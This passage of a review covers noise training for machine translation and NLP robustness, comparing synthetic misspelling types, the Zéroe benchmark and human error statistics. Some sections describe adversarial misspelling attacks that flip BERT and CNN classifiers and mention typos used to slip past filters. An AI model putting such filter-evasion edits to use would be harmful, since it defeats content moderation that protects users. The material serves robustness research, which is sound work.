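Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, did report gains on the Reddit comments. They set out to imitate social-media text as a whole. They first trained a baseline LSTM model to translate French into English, using Europarl, a collection of formal texts from the European Parliament. They then continued its training on 100,000 noisy Europarl sentences, which they produced in two ways.

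The first method from Vaibhav and colleagues adds noise by rule. Each word has a 4% chance of gaining or losing a letter, a 1.5% chance of having a common function word inserted as a grammar error, a 0.7% chance of a swear word and a 0.2% chance of an emoticon. They based these types on Michel and Neubig's description of Reddit noise. Unlike ordinary noise training, the method also alters the English side of the training pairs, so the model learns to produce some of the noise too.

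The other method uses translation to create noise. Vaibhav and colleagues trained a French-to-English model and an English-to-French model, both on TED talks and the Reddit training data. They passed clean French Europarl sentences through the first model and then the second, producing French sentences with changed wording and translation mistakes. In a tagged version, each training sentence began with a label for the collection it came from. Putting the Reddit label in front of a Europarl sentence steered the output toward Reddit's informal style.

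The next table gives BLEU scores on the Reddit test set directly after this additional training and again after further training (fine-tuning) on up to 20,000 real Reddit sentences with their translations.

| Additional training | Before Reddit data | After 10,000 Reddit sentences | After 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.42 | 22.49 | 23.74 |
| Noise from rules | 13.53 | 22.67 | 25.05 |
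| Back-translation, no label | 18.71 | 22.75 | 24.84 |
| Back-translation, Reddit label | 20.49 | 23.89 | 25.75 |

Rule-based noise lowered the score by 0.89 points, even though its spelling errors were insertions and deletions, the two kinds that helped most in Karpukhin and colleagues' ablation. It raised the score only after the model had also trained on real Reddit text, by 0.18 points with 10,000 sentences and 1.31 with 20,000. Karpukhin and colleagues note that the experiment does not isolate the effect of the spelling errors. The swear words in the noise may have caused much of the drop, since Vaibhav and colleagues found on a cleaner test set that swear words lowered the score more than any other type of noise.

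Back-translation with the Reddit label gave a much larger gain, from 14.42 to 20.49. Vaibhav and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the noise, because the baseline had not trained on Reddit sentences. But both models that produced the noise had trained on them, so their output could include Reddit's vocabulary and tone as well as its errors. The 6.07-point gain is therefore weak evidence about the effect of misspellings. Training directly on 20,000 Reddit sentences gained 9.32 points without any synthetic noise.

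Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Neural Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning*, reached a similar view with a transformer. Following Vaibhav and colleagues, they produced noisy text by back-translation. Training on it raised the score on Michel and Neubig's test set from 22.0 to 24.6, and further training on the Reddit data raised it to 34.1. They also built a model with a separate component that tries to recover the clean sentence before translating. They attribute most of that model's improvement to the noisy training text rather than to the cleaning, and therefore to "better domain adaptation".

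Michel and Neubig don't treat the whole problem as adaptation. A model adapting to a new subject mainly has to learn new translations for particular words, such as "sub" for a Reddit community, but noisy text also varies in spelling and breaks grammatical rules. Fine-tuning raised their French-to-English score from 23.3 to 30.3, but the model still left "catho" untranslated and produced nonsense for other parts of the same sentence.

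### Misspelling and style

A program that counts edits may not distinguish a misspelling from an informal spelling. Noise training teaches a model to ignore the difference between a word and its misspelling, which is right for "recieve" but less clearly right for "ouiii", where the extra letters add emphasis.

Human translators make this distinction. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares how translators treated twelve kinds of non-standard language in four data sets of social-media text. They corrected spelling and grammar errors in all four, but carried repeated letters and unusual capitals over into the translation in three. In one of these data sets, they translated "ouiii" as "yesss" and the French "mdr" as "lol". A model that had learned to treat every extra letter as an accident would write "yes" and score lower against such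 a reference, even though it got the meaning right.

Nishimwe and colleagues excluded the Reddit comments because no instructions to the translators are available. Karpukhin and colleagues and Vaibhav and colleagues both tested models against those reference translations. Without the instructions, it is uncertain whether a model scores higher on these tests by standardizing informal spellings or by keeping them.

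Karpukhin and colleagues cite *What to do about bad language on the internet* (2013), by their coauthor Eisenstein, for the view that social media differs from edited text mainly in style and vocabulary. Eisenstein describes two usual responses to such text: normalization, which rewrites it in standard form, and domain adaptation, which adjusts the software to it. Training on random edits is somewhat like normalization, since it teaches the model to translate a misspelled word as if its spelling were standard, but it adds no new words to the model's vocabulary.

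Fujii, Mita and colleagues (2020) measured some of these effects separately in *PheMT*. They took Japanese comments from Michel and Neubig's collection and had crowdworkers replace one non-standard expression per sentence with its dictionary form, leaving the rest unchanged. The difference in a model's performance between the two versions shows the effect of that expression. On average, abbreviations were 5.0 edits away from their full forms, words in an unusual Japanese script or with letters in unusual case were 3.4 edits away from their standard forms, and colloquial spellings were 1.8 edits away. One random edit per word would therefore rarely imitate the first two kinds.

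More training data helped with abbreviations but left a large gap for words in unusual script or case. A model trained on 3.9 million sentence pairs correctly translated 24% of the abbreviations and 31% of their full forms. With 14 million pairs, this gap disappeared. But the model trained on 14 million pairs correctly translated only 14% of the words in unusual script or case, compared with 39% when they appeared in dictionary form, though BLEU for the same sentences rose only from 13.7 to 15.3.

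## Which synthetic edits protect against which others

In Belinkov and Bisk's experiment, training on full scrambles protected against milder scrambles, but training on keyboard errors did not. Later experiments on tagging and classification compared many more pairs of edit types. They suggest that whether training on one type protects against another depends on the two types, on which one the model trains on, and often on the task.

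### Swaps, scrambles and random substitutions

Heigold and colleagues tested noise training on morphological tagging, where a model labels each word with its part of speech and features such as number or tense. They trained separate models on adjacent swaps, inner scrambles and random substitutions, and tested each model on all three. They applied swaps and substitutions at a rate of 10% per character and scrambled every word.

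A model that read words letter by letter and was trained on clean English tagged about 95% of words correctly in clean text, but only about 80% in text with any of the three kinds of noise. Training on the same kind of noise as in the test text brought accuracy back above 90% in each case and hardly changed accuracy on clean text.

Training on substitutions improved accuracy on both swaps and scrambles. Training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambles by about 10% but slightly lowered it on substitutions, and training on scrambles did not help with substitutions either.

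Training on swaps helps with scrambles partly because the two edits overlap. Heigold and colleagues' program works through each word from left to right and can swap the same letter repeatedly, moving it several places along. Overlap can't explain why training on substitutions helps with swaps, because random replacements almost never produce a swap. A more likely explanation is that substitutions train the model not to rely on any single letter. A swap keeps every letter of the word, so a model trained on swaps can still rely on the letters it sees and gets no practice with wrong ones.

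This differs from Belinkov and Bisk's result for keyboard errors, which are also substitutions. Their keyboard errors always came from a neighbouring key, so the translation model may have learned the few likely replacements for each letter. Misspellings may also harm tagging less than translation, because the surrounding words are often enough to identify an unreadable word as a noun, but translating it requires knowing which noun it is. Neither study tested these explanations.

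The pattern was similar in a model with a character CNN and in MarMoT, an older, non-neural statistical tagger. MarMoT was 5–10% less accurate on noisy text. A subword model also behaved similarly overall, but it lost more accuracy than the letter-based model when the training and test noise differed.

Heigold and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in the type of error can matter more than a mismatch in its density. They trained German taggers with substitutions in 10%, 20% or 30% of characters and tested them at various rates. The training rate made little difference, as long as there was some noise. They varied the density only for substitutions, so the comparison may not hold for other types of error.

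They also trained translation models on a mixture of 50% clean sentences, 20% with swaps, 20% with substitutions and 10% with scrambles. The next table gives German-to-English BLEU scores before and after this training, with the share of loss recovered in brackets.

| Test noise | Subword model | Character model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.6 → 30.4 | 30.7 → 30.6 |
| Swaps, 5% | 19.8 → 25.0 (44%) | 25.0 → 29.2 (74%) |
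| Substitutions, 5% | 16.1 → 22.5 (41%) | 21.7 → 27.1 (60%) |
| Inner scrambles | 3.6 → 9.4 (21%) | 5.4 → 20.0 (58%) |

The mixture contained all three families, so these scores do not measure transfer. Training on a family did not guarantee good results on it. The subword model had trained on scrambles but was still barely usable on scrambled text.

### The Zéroe benchmark

*From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) has the widest comparison of families. It introduces a benchmark with ten kinds of character noise, which it calls "attacks" because people sometimes misspell words on purpose to get past automatic filters. Six are new here, and the other four are already familiar: full scrambles, inner scrambles, keyboard errors and natural errors from Wikipedia's edit history.

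| Attack | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intruders | Insert a symbol or space between letters | n.oi.se |
| Disemvowelling | Remove every vowel | ns |
| Truncation | Remove the last letter | nois |
| Segmentation | Join neighbouring words | thenoise |
| Phonetic | Respell the word by its sound | noyze |
| Visual | Replace letters with similar-looking characters | nöisė |

Eger and Benz applied each attack to 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in a text, which they call the low, mid and high levels. For some attacks, including intruders, keyboard errors and visual changes, a higher level also means more edits within each word. The high level is therefore far noisier than ordinary text.

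Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that reads subword tokens, for three tasks. Part-of-speech tagging means labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Toxicity classification means detecting insults, threats and other abuse in online comments. They measured the first two by accuracy and toxicity classification by AUCROC, the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

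They compared three kinds of noise training. The next table gives each one's average gain on noisy text, in percentage points, across all attacks and levels.

| Training noise | Tagging | Inference | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same attack as in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| Every attack except the one in the test | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One other attack | 1 | 3 | 7 |

In all three tasks, matched training helped most, followed by leave-one-out training and then training on a single wrong attack. Training on a single wrong attack gained little in tagging and inference, while leave-one-out training recovered a quarter to a half of the gain from matched training.

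The toxicity figures overstate the transfer, because training on noise also raised the score on clean comments, from 0.93 to between 0.96 and 0.98. Much of the 7-point gain may therefore reflect better classification in general. With natural errors at the high level, the clean-trained model scored 0.90, and training on any single other attack raised this to between 0.94 and 0.96, only slightly more than the improvement on clean text.

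### Gains and losses between pairs

The average gain of one point in tagging combines gains on some pairs with losses on others, and both are common. The next table gives the change in tagging accuracy at the high level compared with clean training, rounded to whole points. Each row is a training attack and each column a test attack. The table omits segmentation because joined words have no proper tag.

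| Trained on | Full scr. | Inner scr. | Intruders | Disemv. | Trunc. | Keyboard | Natural | Phonetic | Visual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full scrambles | **22** | 4 | −8 | −4 | 0 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Inner scrambles | 0 | **18** | −6 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| Intruders | −4 | 1 | **63** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Disemvowelling | 8 | 5 | 10 | **41** | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
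| Truncation | 4 | 3 | 7 | 9 | **18** | 5 | 4 | −2 | 7 |
| Keyboard | 0 | 4 | 11 | 9 | 4 | **22** | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| Natural | 4 | 1 | 30 | 9 | 6 | 7 | **17** | −1 | 4 |
| Phonetic | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | **5** | 1 |
| Visual | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | −1 | **9** |

The 30-point gain on intruders from training on natural errors is probably a copying error. The accuracy used to calculate it, 47.71%, also appears in Eger and Benz's detailed results for the same model on keyboard errors. At the mid level, this model gained only 7 points on intruders.

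Eger and Benz see three groups in these results. The largest contains truncation, disemvowelling, keyboard errors, natural errors, visual changes and intruders, which mostly protect against one another. Eger and Benz suggest that these attacks are alike in removing or replacing characters. Full and inner scrambles form the second group because they destroy letter order, and phonetic attacks form the third.

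In tagging, the two kinds of scramble protect only weakly against each other. Training on full scrambles gained 4 points on inner scrambles, but training on inner scrambles gained almost nothing on full ones. Training on disemvowelled words helped more with each kind of scramble than training on the other kind did. The main similarity between the scrambles is that training on either one lowered accuracy on intruders, keyboard errors and natural errors.

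Training on full scrambles recovered only about 13% of RoBERTa's tagging loss on inner scrambles, compared with about 95% in Belinkov and Bisk's German translation experiment. RoBERTa can learn to handle inner scrambles better than this, even though it reads subword tokens. In the inference task, the same kind of training raised its accuracy on them from 51.6% to 78.1%, recovering 68% of the loss. Eger and Benz had 550,000 training examples for inference and only 13,000 for tagging, so the tagger may have seen too few scrambled words.

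Training on one edit can also protect against another without the reverse being true. In tagging, training on disemvowelling raised accuracy on full scrambles by 8 points, while training on full scrambles lowered accuracy on disemvowelled text by 4 points. On the inference task, training on full scrambles did considerable harm to accuracy on joined words, which fell from 69.1% to 50.9%.

The phonetic attacks are a poor test of transfer because they changed few words. Many of the respellings were identical to the original, and Eger and Benz discarded others that sounded too different. Even at the high attack level, the clean-trained tagger was 89% accurate. Training on any other kind of noise lowered that score by one or two points, about as much as it lowered accuracy on clean text.

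### Whether some edits are better teachers

In tagging, training on attacks that removed or replaced letters gave the broadest protection against other attacks. Training on disemvowelling, keyboard errors or truncation raised scores by an average of 4.5 to 4.8 points across the eight other attacks at the high level. Training on intruders raised them by 0.6, and training on either kind of scramble lowered them by between 1 and 2.

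Some edits destroy more information than others, which might explain this. In *Learning Multi-level Dependencies for Robust Word Recognition*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to recover the correct words from misspelled text, and tested it on the same kind of edit it was trained on. It recognized 98.8% of words with inner scrambles and 97.2% with insertions, but 95.9% with deletions and 90.5% with substitutions. They argue that scrambles and insertions are easier because all the original letters are still there. By the same reasoning, training on edits that destroy letters would make a model rely on the remaining letters and on context, which should also help with other noise. Heigold and colleagues' results for substitutions fit this explanation.

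The pattern was different in Eger and Benz's inference results, where training on full scrambles or intruders raised accuracy by about 7 points on average across the other attacks, while disemvowelling and truncation raised it by 2 points or less. Keyboard errors were the only synthetic attack that transferred well in both tasks. In inference, training on them improved accuracy on all nine other attacks, by 10 points on average. The best training edit therefore seems to depend on the task or on the amount of training data, so a ranking from one experiment doesn't reliably predict the ranking in another.

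### Natural errors in the same benchmark

Natural errors were one of the ten attacks, so Eger and Benz's results are also relevant to the dispute between the two translation studies. The next table shows how different kinds of training affected accuracy on natural errors at the high attack level.

| Training noise | Tagging accuracy | Share of loss recovered | Inference accuracy | Share of loss recovered |
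| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.06 | – | 56.31 | – |
| Natural errors | 66.76 | 36% | 84.06 | 81% |
| All attacks except natural errors | 56.78 | 14% | 67.40 | 33% |
| Keyboard errors | 54.26 | 9% | 69.52 | 39% |
| Truncation | 54.10 | 9% | 53.18 | −9% |
| Full scrambles | 47.83 | −5% | 59.73 | 10% |

The tagging results partly support both sides. Training on natural errors gained 16.7 points, far more than anything else, as Belinkov and Bisk would expect. The best single synthetic family, keyboard errors, gained only 4.2, and training on either kind of scramble hurt performance. But the mixture without natural errors gained 6.7 points, more than any single synthetic family, as Karpukhin and colleagues would expect. This mixture, from Eger and Benz, had little in common with the one Karpukhin and colleagues used. It didn't include adjacent swaps as a separate family, and it inserted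 symbols and spaces instead of letters.

Training on a mixture of edits isn't always better than training on the best single family of edits. In inference, keyboard errors alone gained 13.2 points, while the mixture gained 11.1. The same is true of most tagging tests. At the high level, leave-one-out training beat the best single alternative on only two of the nine attacks, inner scrambles and natural errors. But a mixture is useful when the best family isn't known in advance. On an unseen attack, a family picked at random would have gained about 2 points, and the mixture gained about 4.

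Belinkov and Bisk drew the natural errors in their training and test text from the same list, which may overstate the gap between training on natural errors and training on the mixture. They also altered up to 80% of the words in the test text, so their results don't show how large the gains would be at ordinary error rates.

### Random edits and worst-case edits

In all of these tests, a program chose the edits at random. Other researchers search for the most damaging edit, as a spammer might. Noise training helps much less against such edits, but this need not mean that it fails to transfer between families, because the training and test noise can belong to the same family and differ only in how a program picks the edits.

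Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) define robustness in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* as the share of sentences that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed edit.

Suppose, to simplify, that an attacker can choose among 500 edits to a sentence, and that each has an independent 1% chance of fooling the classifier. A random edit fools it 1% of the time, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 will. If noise training halves the chance for each edit, errors on random typos also fall by half, but the attacker still succeeds 92% of the time. Noise training can therefore seem almost useless against an attacker who chooses the edit, even when it works well against random typos.

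In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) kept to one family of edits, substitutions, and changed only how the edits were chosen. They trained a classifier with a character CNN to sort news stories into four topics. Their attack uses the network's gradients to estimate which substitution would increase the classifier's error most, then searches for combinations that work well together. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a world news story as science and technology.

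The attack succeeded on 98.2% of stories when the classifier had no noise training. Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained a classifier on substitutions that a simpler attacker had found by trying random changes without gradients, and the success rate fell only to 95.6%. Training on substitutions chosen with gradients lowered it to 69.3%. All the training and test edits were substitutions, so this difference must come from how the training edits were selected. Even the better classifier remained vulnerable, partly because the test used a more thorough search than the quick one used for training.

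### One chosen typo against BERT

Pruthi and colleagues attacked BERT, Google's pretrained language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could change one character in a sentence and tried every allowed edit until one changed the model's answer. It could not change the first or last letter of a word, words of fewer than four letters, or very common words such as "the".

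They tried two forms of noise training. One added an equal number of training sentences with one random edit each. The other, adversarial training, repeatedly added misspelled sentences that the current model got wrong. The next table gives accuracy against each kind of chosen edit. Its last column shows a different defense, meant to correct misspelled words before the text goes into BERT.

| Chosen edit | No defense | Random edits | Adversarial training | Word recognizer |
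| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.3 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 88.3 |
| Swap | 64.1 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 88.3 |
| Deletion | 59.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 81.1 |
| Keyboard | 54.3 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Insertion | 46.2 | 43.6 | 50.0 | 78.0 |
| Any of the four | 45.8 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 75.0 |

When an attacker chose one character swap, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 64.1%. Adversarial training raised it only to 69.2%, recovering 19% of the loss. When the attacker could choose from all four families of edits, adversarial training recovered only 3% of the loss, and training on random edits made the model worse.

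It is unclear whether the training and test edits in these results came from different families. Pruthi and colleagues describe the random training edits only as one-character edits, and do not name the families used in either form of training. The instructions published with their code list swaps, deletions, insertions and keyboard errors as options for the attack, but do not specify which were used in training. Each form of training has a single score on clean text, which suggests that one model was used for all the tests, possibly trained on all four families. The results are therefore weak evidence about transfer between families.

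Pruthi and colleagues blame a different mismatch. The trained models had low training error but did not handle attacks on words that were new at test time. On this account, BERT learned to handle misspellings of particular words and learned less about the edits themselves.

The word recognizer's success shows that training on random edits can protect against edits chosen by an attacker. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to recover the correct words from text with random swaps, deletions, insertions and keyboard errors. They argue that this teaches a model more about spelling than training it only to classify reviews as positive or negative. The recognizer's design also helps. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so swapping internal letters doesn't change the representation. That explains why accuracy was 88.3% both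 with and without a chosen swap. When the recognizer doesn't recognize a word, it passes the neutral word "a" to BERT, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to influence BERT.

The number of possible edits of each kind also helps explain why some kinds do more damage than others. With the first and last letters fixed, a seven-letter word allows at most four adjacent swaps and five deletions, but about 150 insertions. Of the four kinds, insertions did the most damage and swaps the least.

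A model that reads small pieces of text can be more robust to random typos but less robust to those an attacker chooses. When the attacker could use any of the four families of edits, the accuracy of a simple model with one vector per word fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. The accuracy of a similar model that read letters fell from 70.3% to 32.6%, and BERT's ended up at 45.8%. The word-based model replaces nearly all misspellings with the same placeholder, so most edits to a word have the same effect. The other two models receive a different input for almost every edit, so the attacker can pick the most damaging one.

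### Augmentation against a search over every word

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, let the attacker put one typo in every word by inserting, deleting or substituting a character, or by swapping two adjacent ones. The first and last letters again stayed fixed. Under these rules, even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has more than 400 million possible versions. The researchers tested BERT on six language tasks, including sentiment analysis, inference and recognizing paraphrases.

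BERT's average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 6.6% on text with harmful typos found by a search. Training on four randomly misspelled versions of each example raised it to 12.2%, recovering only 7% of the loss. This training raised accuracy from 0.7% to 15.4% on one inference task but lowered it from 10.0% to 1.0% on one paraphrase task. These figures may be too favorable, because the search tried only a few edits per word, and only deletions for longer words.

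Jones and colleagues' defense groups words that could turn into the same typo and gives BERT one representative word for each group, so most typos don't change BERT's input. It reached 71.3% accuracy against every allowed typo but lowered accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%.

Jones and colleagues did not test whether noise training transfers to unseen typos. They attacked BERT by scrambling the inner letters of words, which lowered its average accuracy to 15.7%, but they did not test the model trained on random typos against this attack. Their defense scored 81.4% on scrambles with word groups rebuilt for scrambles, so this result doesn't measure transfer either.

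People who misspell by accident do not choose the most harmful mistake, so a model's failure against a worst-case attack is weak evidence about whether noise training helps with natural errors. Training on worst-case edits can even help with natural errors, as Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou found in translation.

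## What human misspellings consist of and which training edits match them

Karpukhin and colleagues explain their result by the effect of deletions and insertions on a character CNN. A more general explanation is that noise training helps with natural misspellings when the training edits cover the edits people make. For example, random deletion sometimes turns "erfahren" into "erfaren", a misspelling people also make. If coverage is the full explanation, the gain from a noise mixture should depend on how many human errors its edits can produce.

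### One edit or several

Researchers have counted misspellings since the 1960s, mostly to build spell-checkers. Damerau's *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964) describes a program based on the assumption that an unknown word contains at most one mistake: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or a swap of two neighbouring letters. Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture consists of the same four edits.

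The next table gives, for four collections, the share of misspelled words with exactly one such mistake. The figures come from *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (Kukich, 1992) and *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* (Ingels, 1996).

| Count by | Text | Words with a single edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damerau | Words that an information retrieval system rejected | about 80% |
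| Pollock and Zamora | Scientific and scholarly databases | 94% |
| Kukich | Typed telephone conversations of deaf people | 78% |
| Mitton | Handwritten essays by 15-year-old pupils | 69% |

These writers and texts have little in common. In Pollock and Zamora's databases, 0.2% of the words contained an error, compared with about 2.4% in the pupils' essays. The first three counts also leave out errors that form another word.

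Mitton (1996) notes in *Spellchecking by computer* that the highest figures, usually 80% to 95%, come mainly from typing errors in very large text files. People who don't know how to spell a word tend to stray further from the correct spelling. For example, "disapont" is missing two letters of "disappoint".

Second-language learners' misspellings are about as close to the correct words as pupils' misspellings are. *LESPELL* (Bexte, Laarmann-Quante and colleagues, 2022) reports an average distance of 1.34 edits for people learning German as a second language and 1.40 for German primary school children. An average of 1.34 means that at least 66% of the learners' errors are a single edit, because every other error takes at least two. One training edit could probably reproduce a larger share, since swapping two letters is one training edit but the standard count treats it as two.

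Both translation studies took some of their German errors from MERLIN, a collection of learners' texts. One random edit per word can therefore produce most of the learners' errors in the German test, but a substantial minority require more than one.

The size of a misspelling, measured in edits, seems to depend on the writer's proficiency and not on whether English is their first language. Flor, Futagi and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, found this pattern in 26,412 misspellings from 3,000 essays typed in two English-language examinations.

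### Which edits people make

The mix of edit types varies more than the number of edits per misspelling. Ingels reports that in Pollock and Zamora's scientific text, 34% of errors were deletions, 27% insertions, 19% substitutions and 12.5% swaps. The remaining 7.5% contained several edits (Kukich gives 6%).

Search queries gave a different order. Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, looked for pairs of similar queries that the same user had typed close together in time into the search engine of HubSpot, a software company. Of the 195,665 typos they found, 39% were substitutions, 33% insertions, 18% deletions and 11% swaps. Their selection rules partly shaped this result. They kept only typos one edit away from the correct query. They also excluded any typo that matched the beginning of the correct query, because the user might have stopped typing,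 so queries missing only the last letter aren't counted.

Writers of examination essays left letters out much more often than they added them. Flor and Futagi (2013) compared the lengths of 21,059 misspellings with those of the intended words. About 38% were shorter, 13% longer and 49% the same length. Most of those with the same length must contain substituted or swapped letters.

Expert and novice typists make different mistakes even when they copy similar text. Kukich describes a study by Grudin in which six expert and eight novice typists copied magazine articles. Most of the experts' errors were insertions, which happened when they hit two adjacent keys at once, while most of the novices' errors were substitutions. Across both groups, 58% of substitutions involved adjacent keys.

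Swaps are the rarest of the four edits in both the scientific text and the search queries. They are also scarce in the 39,171 Twitter typos that *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) analyses. This fits the ablation by Karpukhin and colleagues, whose mixture did almost as well without swaps. The high share of deletions in scientific text and essays also fits their finding that deletions helped most. But frequency alone doesn't explain why insertions helped their model more than substitutions, since people make plenty of both in queries and tweets.

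### Typing slips, spelling errors and real words

Spell-checking research also sorts errors by cause. Kukich distinguishes typographic errors, where the writer knows the spelling but mistypes it ("teh" for "the"), from cognitive errors, where the writer doesn't know the spelling. Phonetic errors are cognitive errors that keep the sound of the word, such as "abiss" for "abyss". It is often impossible to tell the cause from the misspelling. Someone who writes "recieve" may believe it is correct or may have typed two letters in the wrong order.

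Misspellings with the same cause can also differ greatly in size. Kukich gives both "abiss" and "nacherly" as examples of phonetic errors, but "abiss" is one substitution away from "abyss", while "nacherly" is five edits away from "naturally". Training on one random edit per word exposes a model to errors like "abiss" but not to errors like "nacherly".

Learners' misspellings often differ from the correct word by several edits but still sound like it. In an example from Bexte and colleagues, a learner of German wrote "Dreter" for "dritter" ("third"). Apart from the capital letter, the learner substituted "e" for "i" and deleted a "t", and the two words sound similar. A proficient writer is more likely to type something like "driktter", with one stray letter unrelated to the sound.

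Some misspellings form another real word. Flor and colleagues found that 13% of the misspellings in the essays they studied were single words of this kind, such as "they" for "then". This is probably an undercount, because the annotators had not yet searched for them systematically. In the pupils' essays, the figure was 40%. Mitton reports that these pupils often seemed to know both spellings and choose the wrong one, and that they frequently replaced one short grammatical word with another, as in "He name was Mrs Williams".

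Real-word errors, such as "they" typed for "then", limit what coverage can achieve. Training edits can produce many of them, but the misspelled form is also a valid word with its own meaning. A model trained to treat every "they" as a possible "then" would do worse on correct sentences. The model has to use the rest of the sentence to decide which word was meant, and training on random edits may not teach it to do so.

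Other errors join or split words, as in "niceday" or "with out". Wrongly split words make up 13% of the German learners' errors that Bexte and colleagues collected. Neither translation study tested such errors, because Belinkov and Bisk collected only replacements of one word by another. Their natural noise therefore omits some of the errors that character edits within a word cannot produce, so coverage looks somewhat better than it would on ordinary text.

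### The German errors as edits

Belinkov and Bisk inspected about 40 of the German errors in their data by hand. They classed 34% as phonetic and 32% as omitted letters. The rest were wrong verb forms, swapped letters, insertions, spelling variants and other errors. They argue that their synthetic noise does not directly capture the two largest groups, so they call for noise based on sounds and grammar.

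They print 21 misspellings as examples. The next table keeps their labels but sorts the misspellings by the edits that produce them.

| Label | One deletion | One substitution | One swap | Several edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phonetic | Trozdem, gekrigt | Tud, zieht, Naturlich | – | Näturlich |
| Omission | erfaren, Babysiter, sebst, Hausschue | – | – | – |
| Verb form | – | – | – | wonnen, forzusetzen, wünchen |
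| Key swap | – | – | Eltren, Diene, nichst, Bhan | – |
| Other | – | Hausausgabe | – | Agromelationen, Temer, Deitellhandfachfrau |

The phonetic errors fall into three columns. "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless") lacks a "t" that doesn't affect the sound, and "gekrigt" for "gekriegt" ("got") lacks an "e" that only marks the vowel as long. Both are single deletions, like the omissions in the row below. "Tud" for "Tut" ("does") is a substitution that happens because a "d" at the end of a German word sounds like a "t". "Näturlich" for "Natürlich" ("naturally") has two wrong letters because the writer put the dots on the wrong vowel.

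Labeling an error by its cause therefore does not show which training edit covers it. A program that deletes letters at random, as Karpukhin and colleagues' did, can produce "Trozdem" without any knowledge of German sounds. Belinkov and Bisk's argument for linguistic knowledge is stronger for the verb forms. "Forzusetzen" is four edits away from "fortsetzt" ("continues"), and random edits would almost never produce it.

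Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture can produce 13 of the 21 misspellings with one edit: all six deletions, all four substitutions and three of the four swaps. The fourth swap, "nichst" for "nichts" ("nothing"), moves the last letter, which their program never does.

Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise can produce only the four swaps, and it can produce "nichst" only by full scrambling. None of the four single substitutions replaces a letter with its neighbour on a German keyboard, so their keyboard noise would not have produced any of them. The difference between 13 and 4 is good evidence for the coverage explanation, but the examples are few, and Belinkov and Bisk chose them to illustrate categories, not to show how common each edit is. For instance, the list contains no single insertion, although their sample did contain insertions.

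Incomplete coverage of the misspellings also helps explain why training on the mixture recovered only half the loss in German. Seven of the 21 misspellings need several edits, and "zieht" ("pulls"), written for "sieht" ("sees"), is itself a real word. Even a model that had learned to undo any single edit would still face both kinds of error.

### Sound-based substitutions

Substitutions fit this explanation least well. People make many of them, and half of the phonetic errors in the German examples are single substitutions. Yet training on random substitutions alone slightly lowered the German score on natural errors, while leaving them out of the mixture lowered it by more than three points. If coverage were all that mattered, substitutions should have helped both alone and in the mixture.

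Part of the answer may be that there are far more ways to replace a letter than to delete one, so random substitutions rarely match the ones people make. With a 26-letter alphabet, Karpukhin and colleagues' program turns "sieht" into "zieht" about once in 1,250 occurrences, but "erfahren" into "erfaren" about once in 80. For all but the most common words, the training data is much more likely to include the deletion that people make than the substitution.

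Random substitutions also lack the regularity of human ones. The "z" in "zieht" is a clue to the missing "s", because the two letters can represent similar sounds in German. A random wrong letter gives no information about the right one, so a model can at best learn to ignore it and rely on the other letters. Training on sound-based substitutions could teach the model which letters people tend to swap, which would be a reason to make these substitutions a separate type of training noise.

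Neither point explains why substitutions help in the mixture. One possible reason is that errors such as "Dreter" combine a substitution with a deletion, and a model may need practice with each to handle both together. This is a guess, because Karpukhin and colleagues did not break their results down by type of error.

However, uniform edits already produce many sound-based errors. Kukich describes a study of 1,377 English misspellings by Yannakoudakis and Fawthrop, who found that writers often leave out a silent "h", as in "agast" and "tecniques", and often double a single consonant or write a double consonant as a single one. These errors follow the sound of the word, but they are also deletions and insertions of letters.

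One program can serve several languages more easily for typing errors than for spelling errors. *Utilization of a Lexicon for Spelling Correction in Modern Greek* says that typing errors depend on the keyboard, while spelling errors depend on how a particular language writes its sounds. Sound-based noise would therefore need separate rules or data for each language, which Karpukhin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

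### Experiments with realistic noise

Kuznetsov and Urdiales compared realistic typos with uniform ones, but in a spelling corrector rather than a translation model or classifier. From typos in search queries, they calculated how often people make each kind of edit, where in the query it falls and which letters replace which. The replacements reflected neighbouring keys and similar sounds. They then trained one transformer on typos with these patterns and an identical one on typos where every type of edit and every position was equally likely.

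The table gives the percentage of human misspellings that each model corrected. The first test uses the same search typos that the patterns came from, and the others use existing collections of English misspellings.

| Test collection | Uniform typos | Realistic typos | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search typos | 43.7 | 56.8 | 13.1 |
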